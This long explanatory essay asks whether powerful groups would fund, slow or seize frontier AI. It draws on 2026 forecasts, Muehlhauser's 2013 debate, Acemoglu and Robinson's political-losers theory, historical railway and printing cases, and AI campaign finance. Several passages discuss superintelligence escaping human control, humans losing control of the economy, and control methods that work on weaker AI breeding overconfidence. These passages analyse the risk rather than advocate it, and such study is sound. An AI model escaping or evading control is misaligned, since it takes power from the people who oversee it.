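# Would Powerful Groups Try to Control or Slow Advanced AI?

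## Who the elites are and what the question asks

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, called AI labs, train these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training needs data, skilled researchers and above all compute, meaning specialised chips and the time they spend running. Developers use the chips to adjust billions of numbers inside a program until it performs its tasks well, rather than writing the program line by line. Very few organisations can afford to train a frontier system.

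That leaves a small number of people with a great deal of influence over the technology's direction. Writers have speculated for decades about whether such people would fund it, hold it back, or seize it. Most of the speculation concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every field. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses nearly the same definition, AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI that is unbeatable in only one field does not qualify. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for more than 160 years, but the same round-up described AI as remarkably bad at writing.

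### Who the elites are

An elite is a small group whose money, office or control of an organisation gives it far more influence over events than its size alone would. At least five such groups matter for frontier AI. Lab leaders decide what to train and when to release it. Major investors decide whether the labs can pay for this work, and the chip makers that supply the labs have some of the same leverage. Heads of government can fund a lab, regulate it or shut it down. Security agencies see an advanced model as a weapon and as something a rival might steal. Wealthy donors pay for safety research, think tanks and election campaigns.

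The elite groups want different things, and they quarrel in public. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the White House openly disagreed about AI safety rules, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, treats safety as an engineering problem and expects the labs to solve it, a view that Mowshowitz, in *AI #188* (2026), thinks is mistaken. In November, critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand power over to AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered them at length, as Mowshowitz noted.

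### What they might do, and how they might come to act alike

An elite might fund AI, slow it or try to dominate it. A landowner in a town where a company wants to open a supermarket has similar options. She might buy shares in the venture, object to the building permit, or buy every suitable site so that any supermarket in town has to be hers. These are easy to confuse from outside because one person can do them in turn. Once her own store is open, for example, she may oppose a second one because of the traffic it would bring. An AI lab that asks for stricter rules may likewise want a slower pace, a lead over smaller rivals, or both. Others want a slowdown that gives no one an advantage. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed that the United States and China temporarily pause frontier research together. Semafor compared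 the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

When several powerful people do the same thing at the same time, the cause may be shared interest, open coordination or a secret plan. Shared interest means that they have the same incentives but no agreement, as when two neighbouring filling stations both raise their prices because the wholesale price of petrol went up overnight. Open coordination means that rivals agree to act together, in public or in talks they acknowledge, as when the stations' owners put up a joint notice that both will close at midnight. A secret plan is an agreement that the parties hide from everyone else, as when the owners privately settle next week's price by telephone. A driver who sees identical prices cannot tell whether the owners agreed on them or both responded to the wholesale price. Popular claims about elites and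 AI often infer a secret plan from similar behaviour alone.

Shared interest explains much of what the labs do. Each wants to guard its research methods, with or without an agreement with the others. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 on the pace of research inside Anthropic, the company redacted the most important evidence on the ground that it could help competitors. The labs also coordinate openly. In the autumn of 2026 the major technology leaders had lunch at the White House and signed a "morally binding" accord on AI safety, which, Mowshowitz wrote, cleared the labs to meet and agree on safety standards. The AI companies' public statements of September 2026 in favour of slowing down are another example.

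### How near superintelligence is

The best-known forecasts shortened abruptly in November 2026. On the 10th, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is most of the way to superintelligence, arrives before 2028. Their main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise METR), with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland's own median date for the superhuman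 researcher had been around 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz says it is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. Mother Jones found that even among people who fear such systems, most still expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

These dates are uncertain. Less than a year earlier, the same group had forecast superintelligence for 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's 80% figure, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) and METR concedes. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from OpenAI's and Google's own data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply.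 Both findings may be right, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and real work is messier. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also argue that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, as Noahpinion summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Broader panels give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, if it arrives this century. The survey defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation. But the survey closed in May, six months before METR's report, and by then AI had almost reached one of the experts' year-end forecasts. The median expert expected AI to complete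 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and METR measured a model at just over three hours in early May. Mowshowitz seems right that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing happens in 2027.

### Muehlhauser's question

In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of smarter-than-human AI. That year he asked whether the world's elite decision-makers would handle the creation of AI at human level and beyond "just fine", without the special efforts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary. His question was about elites' competence, which is separate from whether they might try to seize the technology for themselves. A group could be very good at seizing it while handling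 everything else badly.

Muehlhauser gave four reasons for concern. Otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety. Many people who had believed AI was imminent had not taken its safety very seriously. Elites had mishandled other large problems, such as the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. And AI might arrive rather suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

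Against these he set an argument for hope. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, and added that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. It runs as follows:

1. If visible signs precede AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signs probably will precede AI.
3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If they take them, they will handle the creation of AI just fine.

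The evidence offered for the first step is effective action on asteroids and the large sums spent on limiting climate change. A further reason given is that selfishness may favour caution more with AI than with the climate, because an AI disaster would not spare the rich. The second step rests on the history of the field, where insights take years of small adjustments and performance mostly climbs smoothly. The last step relies on the claims that leaders can find good experts by simple rules of thumb, such as looking for a Nobel Prize, that early AI systems can help make later ones safe, and that arms races can be overcome.

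Muehlhauser noted that the argument is not deductively valid. Each step is only probable, so the doubts compound. He put the chance of no visible signs at more than 10%, so the second step has at most a 90% chance of holding. If elites have a 70% chance of acting on the signs and their measures have a 60% chance of being enough (both figures invented for illustration), the hopeful outcome has a probability of at most 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38%. The point about selfishness is also doubtful. As one reader objected at the time, whoever is cautious still bears the burden of caution, while carelessness harms everybody, as with climate change. In reply to his own argument, Muehlhauser also said that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their safety measures would probably fall short.

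### What Wei Dai, Sinick and Christiano expected

In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser (2013) answered "probably not" and published a collection of other people's opinions. He warned that the collection did not represent any particular group and was weak evidence about the truth. The pessimists included the economist James Miller, who feared that rival nations would race. Three of the forecasts, none of which involves a secret plan, are specific enough to check against later events.

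The cryptographer Wei Dai expected elites to be slow to take superintelligence seriously. He argued that methods such as reward and punishment, trade and the law really do control weaker AI, and that each success would lull elites into deploying smarter systems and spending more on capability. Meanwhile, research into methods that might control a superintelligence would dwindle, even though those methods depend on hard philosophical problems that take a long time to solve. By the time elites took superintelligence seriously, even an effort as large as the Manhattan Project could not find enough people with the right talent. Mainstream elites might then make a "last-minute scramble" to slow AI down and study how to control it, but this would likely come too late to matter.

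Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that leaders would handle advanced AI about as well as human limits allow. He pointed out that the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and had used two. He added that even people who care nothing for the distant future had a motive to prevent an AI catastrophe, since it would kill them too. He held that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and increasingly so over time. When readers pressed him, he said more definitely that scientists would persuade policy advisers, who would persuade leaders, and that this change of outlook would come well before AI was imminent. Critics answered that powerful people have shown skill at getting power, which might not help them deal with an unfamiliar technical danger. Sinick also cautioned that the risk of disaster could be high even if people responded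 about as well as they could.

His own later work counts somewhat against him. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) gives the first results of a study MIRI asked him to do on how policy-makers had handled comparable problems. The 2008 financial crisis hurt a very broad range of people, including many of the powerful, yet the powerful failed to foresee and prevent it. Senior officials had ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, and no existing agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick called this "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would succeed with AI. The Cuban missile crisis bears more directly on his point about motive, because the leaders had strong personal reasons to avoid a war. He wrote that even if the chance of all-out nuclear war was only 1%, the way they handled the crisis is evidence against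 elites handling AI well. He had studied the case only briefly and called this conclusion a guess. The response to the chemicals that damage the ozone layer looked like a possible success, but he had studied that only briefly too.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected serious observers to see fairly clearly, perhaps years ahead, that AI able to compete with people across the board would soon be available. In his main scenario, researchers then move to the relevant problems, and governments start to worry about safety and the effects on society. He thought humans were very unlikely to keep control of the world economy once machines did nearly all the work, but he expected people inside and outside government to be studying that problem well beforehand. His hope for controlling AI rested on gradual progress. Developers would meet a slightly easier control problem, with slightly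 lower stakes, before each hard one. Since a badly controlled system is worth less, they would also have about as much incentive to fix control as to add capability. He also listed what could go wrong.

Christiano now sits on OpenAI's board, so he belongs to one of the elites whose conduct he was forecasting. In November 2026, speaking for himself, he saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government, Mother Jones reported. He called for a pause until security and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) are much better.

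## When powerful groups gain or lose by blocking a technology

Christiano wants a pause because he fears a disaster. In the best-known economic theory of why rulers hold back useful technologies, rulers fear losing their own position. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, began with the puzzle of why any ruler would not want railways, which make a country richer and so let its ruler collect more tax. By 1850 the American network was about 14,500 km long, the British one about 9,800 km and the German one nearly 5,900 km, while the Habsburg empire had less than 1,400 km of line and the Russian empire about 500 km.

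### Losing income and losing power

Acemoglu and Robinson raise two objections to what they call the economic-losers hypothesis, which was the usual explanation for why technologies are blocked. It holds that people who live off an old technology block the new one to protect their income. The first objection is that such people seldom succeed. The Luddites, skilled English weavers who lost their work to machines, fought mechanisation and failed. The second is that a group strong enough to stop a technology should also be strong enough to let it in and tax the profits. For example, a canal company that controlled parliament could allow railways and take a share of every ticket. It would refuse only if it expected the railway owners to win control of parliament and abolish the tax.

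Acemoglu and Robinson proposed a political-losers hypothesis, which says that the groups that block a technology are those that hold political power and expect to lose it because of the technology. Under this hypothesis, groups without power may want to block a technology but cannot, while groups whose power is secure have no need to. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate the groups that expect to lose power, because once they lose it they cannot enforce the promise.

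Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, turned the idea into a model of a ruler and his citizens. Each period runs as follows:

1. The ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α, a number greater than 1.
2. Chance determines how costly it would be to replace him.
3. The citizens keep him or replace him, whichever leaves them better off. A new ruler always adopts.
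4. Whoever is in power taxes the output.

Two further numbers describe the ruler's position. The first, μ, is his advantage as the incumbent, meaning how costly he is to remove. The second, γ, is at least 1 and measures how much of that advantage adoption destroys. As long as his removal is possible but not certain, a ruler who adopts survives with probability ½ + μ, and one who blocks survives with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). The last term is there because citizens are readier to remove a ruler who denies them the extra output. Weighing income by the odds of keeping it, the ruler adopts if

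α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

He is more likely to block when γ is large, or when α is close to 1 and the technology offers little.

Adopting a new technology can weaken a ruler. New industries enrich people outside the ruling group, who can use the money to challenge it. They also change where unrest is likely, so a ruler who used to know which provinces to garrison has to spread his troops thinly. And a ruler who has stayed in power under the old conditions may not be able to manage new ones.

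### A worked example

These figures are invented and leave out most of the model. A ruler earns 100 from the existing economy, or 120 with railways, if he keeps power, and nothing if he loses it. He has a 0.9 chance of keeping power if he blocks railways and a 0.7 chance if he adopts them. Blocking is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 to him and adopting 0.7 × 120 = 84, so he blocks, although railways would make the country a fifth richer. In the other rows, only his chances of keeping power change.

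| Ruler | Odds if he blocks | Odds if he adopts | Value of blocking | Value of adopting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneasy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 90 | 84 | Blocks |
| Uneasy, with a strong foreign rival | 0.65 | 0.7 | 65 | 84 | Adopts |
| Secure | 0.95 | 0.9 | 95 | 108 | Adopts |
| Exposed to competition | 0.5 | 0.45 | 50 | 54 | Adopts |

Adopting the technology raises a ruler's income from 100 to 120. A ruler with no foreign rival will therefore adopt it if his chance of staying in power is at least 100/120, or about 83%, of what it would be if he blocked it. The secure ruler (95%) and the exposed ruler (90%) would adopt, but the uneasy ruler (78%) would block.

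So rulers are most likely to block a technology when they are neither safe nor fully exposed. A secure ruler has little to fear from the change. An exposed one doesn't have much safety to preserve, and in the full model he can lose more support by refusing the extra output than he would through the upheaval. Acemoglu and Robinson regard this pattern as their paper's new result. They also find that an outside threat discourages blocking, because a poorer country is easier to invade. The example keeps the adopter's odds at 0.7 for simplicity, but in the paper an invader may endanger both rulers who adopt and rulers who block, with those who block in more danger.

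A ruler is also more likely to block a technology when he gains more from office apart from taxing the economy. Suppose every ruler in the table also receives 100 from estates worked by serfs, whatever the technology, for as long as he stays in power. The exposed ruler can now expect 0.5 × 200 = 100 if he blocks and 0.45 × 220 = 99 if he doesn't, so he blocks too. An educated workforce makes a ruler less likely to block, because it makes industry more valuable relative to the estates.

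### Railways and factories in the nineteenth century

The Habsburg emperor Francis I fits the theory closely. He refused planners' scheme for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and the empire had no such line until after his death in 1835. His officials feared that factories would create a working class with revolutionary ideas. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the Russian state feared that industry would gather rebellious workers in the cities and that railways would let them travel. It changed its policy only after defeat in the Crimean War in the 1850s showed how weak its backwardness had made it. The earlier fear had some basis, because industrialisation did bring unrest, culminating in the revolution of 1905.

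British landowners also stood to lose money. In 1846 parliament abolished the Corn Laws, which had protected their grain from foreign competition, and from the 1870s rents and land prices fell. Yet they did not resist industry. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this was because the landowners were politically safe, as the House of Lords protected their interests until after 1906 and they could extend the vote gradually. Landowners in all these countries faced similar economic losses but behaved differently, which is the main evidence that fear of losing power matters more than fear of losing income.

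Germany can be compared with itself over time. Until about 1850, the Prussian landed nobility, the Junkers, opposed factories in the east because they feared socialism, and the authorities distrusted railways. The nobility's resistance faded as it allied itself with industrialists and gained a near-veto over national legislation. The nobility seems to have stopped blocking once it became secure, but Britain and France were also pulling ahead at the time, so either of the theory's two results could explain the change.

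Japan is the clearest case of an outside threat. In *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, the economic historian Mokyr (1997) writes that its rulers had severely limited foreign trade and even eliminated the making and use of muskets to keep a monopoly on violence. American warships arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853, and rapid industrialisation followed.

### What historians contest

The Russian case is weaker evidence than the theory needs. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one railway under Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, and quote a historian who says the state deliberately held development back. But a short line to a suburban palace opened in 1837, and Nicholas himself signed the decree for the line from St Petersburg to Moscow in 1842, as the Presidential Library's *Anniversary of the first government railway in Russia grand opening* records. The historian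 Haywood, quoted in The Worthy House's *Russia Enters the Railway Age* (2025), argues that Nicholas's government supplied the initiative for modernisation, "with the Tsar himself in the forefront". Several of his ministers did oppose railways, but one of them, the finance minister Kankrin, thought a national network was beyond any real possibility, which is a worry about what Russia could manage, not about revolution.

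Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce estimates of industrial output per head that raise a further problem for the theory. On a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100, output in 1860 was 15 in Germany, 11 in Austria-Hungary and 8 in Russia. By 1913 it was 85, 32 and 20. Most of the gap with Germany therefore opened after the Habsburg and Russian rulers had dropped their opposition. Early blocking may have done lasting damage, but something else must have mattered too.

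A ruler's security is also hard to measure without looking at what happened to him. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations speculative and ask for proper statistical tests. Arslanov (2016), in *Geography, institutions and the roots of global inequality*, finds a systematic bias in how they read historical cases in their later book, *Why Nations Fail*. He thinks they understate causes of growth other than institutions. Economists nevertheless regard the theory highly. When Acemoglu and Robinson shared the 2024 economics prize with Simon Johnson, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) credited a series of their papers with helping to explain why institutions persist or change.

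### Guilds and other organised resistance

Mokyr gives more weight than Acemoglu and Robinson do to resistance from people who would lose money. His main example is the craft guild, an association that controlled a trade in a town. Many guilds began by training apprentices and guarding quality, and the historian S. R. Epstein defends them for passing on technical knowledge. Mokyr argues that over time they froze technology through rules on prices, procedures and participation. An innovator who may not undercut his competitors, must follow the prescribed method and needs the guild's permission to work has little use for a better technique. As late as 1855, the Viennese cabinetmakers sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a way of making furniture from bent wood, because he was not a registered cabinetmaker. The court protected him by granting his workshop an imperial privilege.

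Guilds had legal powers that the Luddites lacked, so their example is consistent with the political-losers hypothesis. But people who don't control a government can sometimes get it to act for them. Mokyr notes that in a market a person can decline to buy a product but cannot stop anyone else from buying it. Those who expect to lose therefore try to move the decision to a parliament, a court or a licensing board. In the late nineteenth century, German shopkeepers persuaded the major German states to put a special tax on department stores. They held back a competitor without controlling any government, so Acemoglu and Robinson go too far when they write that economic losers without political power cannot impede progress.

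Research on guilds shows a pattern similar to the one for rulers. In the model in Desmet and Parente's *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, workers successfully block a new technology only in medium-sized markets. In small markets, workers do not organise because no firm can afford the technology. In large markets, profits are big enough for firms to overcome resistance. Outside pressure also helps overcome resistance here. A VoxEU column describes how the textile industry of Lille relaxed its guild's training rules in the late seventeenth century, when rural weavers outside the guilds began to compete with it. Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, later gave such competition between places more weight than market size.

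Mokyr finds few cases in which owners of capital fought a new technique, because they can usually buy into it. When steam engines made good water-mill sites less valuable, Lancashire mill owners installed steam engines. Craftsmen behave differently because a weaver of fifty, for example, cannot replace his skills so easily. Mokyr makes an exception for owners who have reason to resist because patents or a lack of credit shut them out of the new technology.

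### The disputed case of Ottoman printing

The Ottoman Empire had no officially sanctioned press for Turkish, which it wrote in Arabic letters, until the late 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) argue that the sultans relied on religious scholars to persuade people to obey and pay their taxes. The scholars' standing came from teaching in person, and cheap books would have ended their monopoly on knowledge. They also note that the Ottomans quickly adopted firearms, which made taxes easier to collect, so a general dislike of novelty cannot explain the delay in printing.

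In this model, a ruler can allow some uses of a technology and ban others, stopping where the loss of obedience would outweigh the extra wealth. That would explain why Jewish immigrants could run a press in Istanbul from 1493, and Armenians from the 1560s, as long as they printed in their own alphabets.

Many books say that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and that his son renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death. No one has found either decree. Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the story to early modern European writers and says nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted it from them. In the introduction to her essay, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she argues that the surviving sources do not support a ban. Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* notes that scholars have also blamed the delay in Ottoman printing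 on opposition from scribes, a lack of buyers and the difficulty of printing Arabic letters.

Coşgel and colleagues accept that the decrees are doubtful but still infer a severe restriction, because printers outside the empire were setting Arabic type by the early sixteenth century and the permission of the 1720s declared that printing would be "unveiled like a bride", as if something had been hiding it. The lack of buyers is harder for them to dismiss. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* describes the first Turkish press as the product of chance in a society that was not ready for it, and dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century. If a ban had been the main obstacle, presses should have multiplied soon after the sultan gave permission. A late start is therefore poor evidence of blocking without evidence that people wanted the technology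 and could have used it.

### Who should want to block AI

Applying the theory to AI requires asking separately whether AI would reduce each group's income and whether it would reduce that group's power.

Investors in AI gain on both counts. Even investors in older industries are mostly in the position of the Lancashire mill owners and can buy shares in the replacement. They should not want to block AI in general, but they may well want to block someone else's AI. In the 2000 version of the theory, the incumbent is a monopolist who faces a rival with a better product. Today's counterpart is a lab or its backers asking for rules that only a large company can afford to follow. Such rules would limit participation, as a guild's rules did. Lab leaders have the same incentives, since their influence comes from AI itself. The theory in its ordinary form does not explain any requests they make for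 a slowdown that would bind their own lab as tightly as its rivals.

The industries that AI displaces have the clearest economic motive to resist. Their owners can often switch, but translators, programmers and lawyers have put years into skills that may lose their value. These workers have no direct control over the labs, so they are more likely to resist within their own trades, through licensing rules, lawsuits and union contracts, than to halt the training of frontier systems. Not every union would resist. Mokyr observes that Swedish and German unions after 1945 joined coalitions to raise productivity because they were so large that their members shared in the gains.

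Elected governments resemble the exposed ruler. They can lose office at the next election, they need growth and many of them have foreign rivals, so in the model they would adopt AI. But the model's citizens care only about income, while real voters may also blame a government for the jobs that AI destroys. Even a small shift can change the choice. If adopting cuts the exposed ruler's odds to 0.4 instead of 0.45, adopting is worth 48 and blocking is worth 50, so the ruler would block. For elected governments, the forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the public comes to like AI.

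A one-party state is likely to adopt AI if the party feels secure. If the party fears its citizens, it is likely to hesitate unless it fears a foreign rival more. Coşgel and colleagues' interpretation of Ottoman policy suggests a third course, in which the party welcomes uses that strengthen the state and restricts the rest. It might welcome AI for watching citizens, as the Ottomans welcomed firearms, and restrict AI that answers any question citizens ask, as they restricted the printing press. Acemoglu and Robinson's model doesn't cover surveillance, because they assume that a new technology never adds to an incumbent's advantage. A ruler who gains an advantage from a technology has no dilemma about adopting it. Security agencies everywhere have similar reasons to want AI for themselves and to keep it from others, as Japan's rulers did with muskets.

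That leaves few groups likely to try to stop AI altogether, mainly skilled workers who cannot retrain and insecure rulers with no strong foreign rival. Most elites with direct influence over frontier AI will probably want more of it, on terms that favour themselves. American and Chinese policy is a separate test of these forecasts.

### When the technology might end everyone's power

In all the historical cases, power moved from some people to others, but superintelligence might take it from everyone, including the people who built it. A leader who believes this should put his chance of keeping power after adopting it close to zero, and would therefore block it even if his position is now secure.

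The outside threat also differs, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger its own builder, while a foreign railway endangered only the countries that had none. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of two rival states earns 100, or 120 if it builds superintelligence. If either builds it, both governments have only a 0.2 chance of keeping power. If neither does, each has a 0.9 chance. A government that is sure its rival will build can expect 24 if it builds too and 20 if it doesn't, so it builds. If it is sure its rival will hold back, it can expect 24 from building and 90 from holding back, so it holds back. Rivalry therefore pushes the two states to build only while they cannot rely on each other to hold back.

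These choices depend on what leaders believe. A leader who is confident of controlling the system might put his odds after building it at 0.95. Building would then be worth 114 to him, compared with 90 for mutual restraint, and he would go ahead whatever his rival did. The rulers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model know their odds, but leaders today disagree widely about theirs. If Wei Dai was right, each success in controlling a weaker system will make them more confident than they should be.

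The theory also assumes that the technology is good for society. In the model it costs nothing and raises output, so anyone who blocks it is acting selfishly and leaves everyone else worse off. Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, allows that resistance can sometimes benefit society by providing stability. If AI could kill large numbers of people, a ruler who blocks it purely to save himself may save his subjects too. A selfish motive for slowing AI down therefore does not prove that slowing it down would be a mistake.

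## Who pays for frontier AI and for the politics around it

If most wealthy groups want more AI on terms that suit them, their spending should reflect that. Spending is better evidence than speeches because it costs the spender something, although a group may have several motives for one payment. A cloud company that buys shares in a lab may want a profit, a customer for its data centres or influence over what the lab does.

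### Why frontier AI costs so much

A lab pays for compute to train the final version of a model, to run the many experiments needed to work out how to train it, and later to answer customers' requests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

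Data centres take years to plan, build and connect to the grid, so a lab has to order capacity long before it knows whether customers will pay for it. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). That equals about thirteen years of sales at its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. But revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and if it grew only another fourfold, the commitments would equal just over three years of sales. Ordering too little capacity is also expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on costly short-term computing contracts.

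The larger losses in the headlines are harder to interpret. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Fortune explains that most of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Such a charge usually grows as the company becomes more valuable, so it is a poor measure of how much cash the company is using up.

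Commitments on this scale make it harder for a lab to slow down. It could keep selling its existing models, but it would still owe money for the computing it ordered when it expected to have better ones. This would be true even if every rival had to slow down too.

### What investors and suppliers can demand

Investors can attach conditions to their money. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled, did not restructure as a for-profit company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed a restructuring that October. Investors also have power beyond their contracts. OpenAI's board did not need any investor's consent to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft, the largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff. Nearly all the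 staff threatened to accept, and Altman returned to OpenAI within days.

Cloud companies often both invest in AI labs and supply them. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and rent it computing power, so part of their investment returns to them as fees. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Much of the money for AI therefore comes from lenders who have no vote on how a lab behaves, though they can charge more for the next loan or refuse it.

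Nvidia designs most of the specialised AI chips. In 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). When chips are scarce, Nvidia can choose which customers to serve first. It depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on the Dutch company ASML for its most advanced machines. A refusal by any of these companies could badly hurt a lab. But Nvidia has little reason to favour one lab or to slow them all, because a chip maker earns more when many labs compete for its chips than when one dominant lab can bargain down the price.

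### What weakens their hold

A lab that one investor turns away can usually find another. Anthropic can use the rivalry between Amazon and Google to its advantage, and it can run its models on either company's chips as well as on Nvidia's. Having alternatives protects successful labs much more than struggling ones. To hold back the whole industry, investors and suppliers would have to act together, but each would gain by continuing to fund or supply labs when the others stopped.

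Open-weight models also limit control, because anyone can download and run them and nobody can recall them once they are out. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put them some months behind the best closed models, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, leading the open-weight group. For many customers a slightly weaker model is enough. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, is undercutting it with the open-weight model Ergo. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

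This limit has weaknesses. Users still need compute to run an open-weight model, and its developer can keep the next one closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max in November 2026. A lag of a few months also matters more when models improve faster. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, the same lag now covers about twice as much progress.

Better algorithms also make existing abilities cheaper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $600 million today would cost $100 million in a year and about $17 million in two. Latecomers can therefore reach today's frontier for far less money, which prevents anyone from keeping a given level of ability to themselves for long. Efficiency gains do much less to help latecomers catch up with the leaders,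 who can use the same savings to move further ahead and who keep many of their own improvements secret.

### Two networks of campaign money

American law lets a super PAC raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it stays independent of the candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the November 2026 congressional elections.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The industry has reason to worry about the states. *The Coming AI Backlash*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025. In July 2025, an attempt to stop states from regulating AI for ten years failed in the Senate by 99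 votes to 1, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew summary of a Politico investigation.

The network's largest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that $100 million came from a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, and $25 million from the Brockmans. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to President Trump's super PAC, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*.

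Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to support stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. That was half of what the nonprofit had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, since a gift that pays for other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Some of those donors are anonymous, which has fed accusations of a hidden campaign.

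Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg story published when a few races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter rules |
| Best-known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei |
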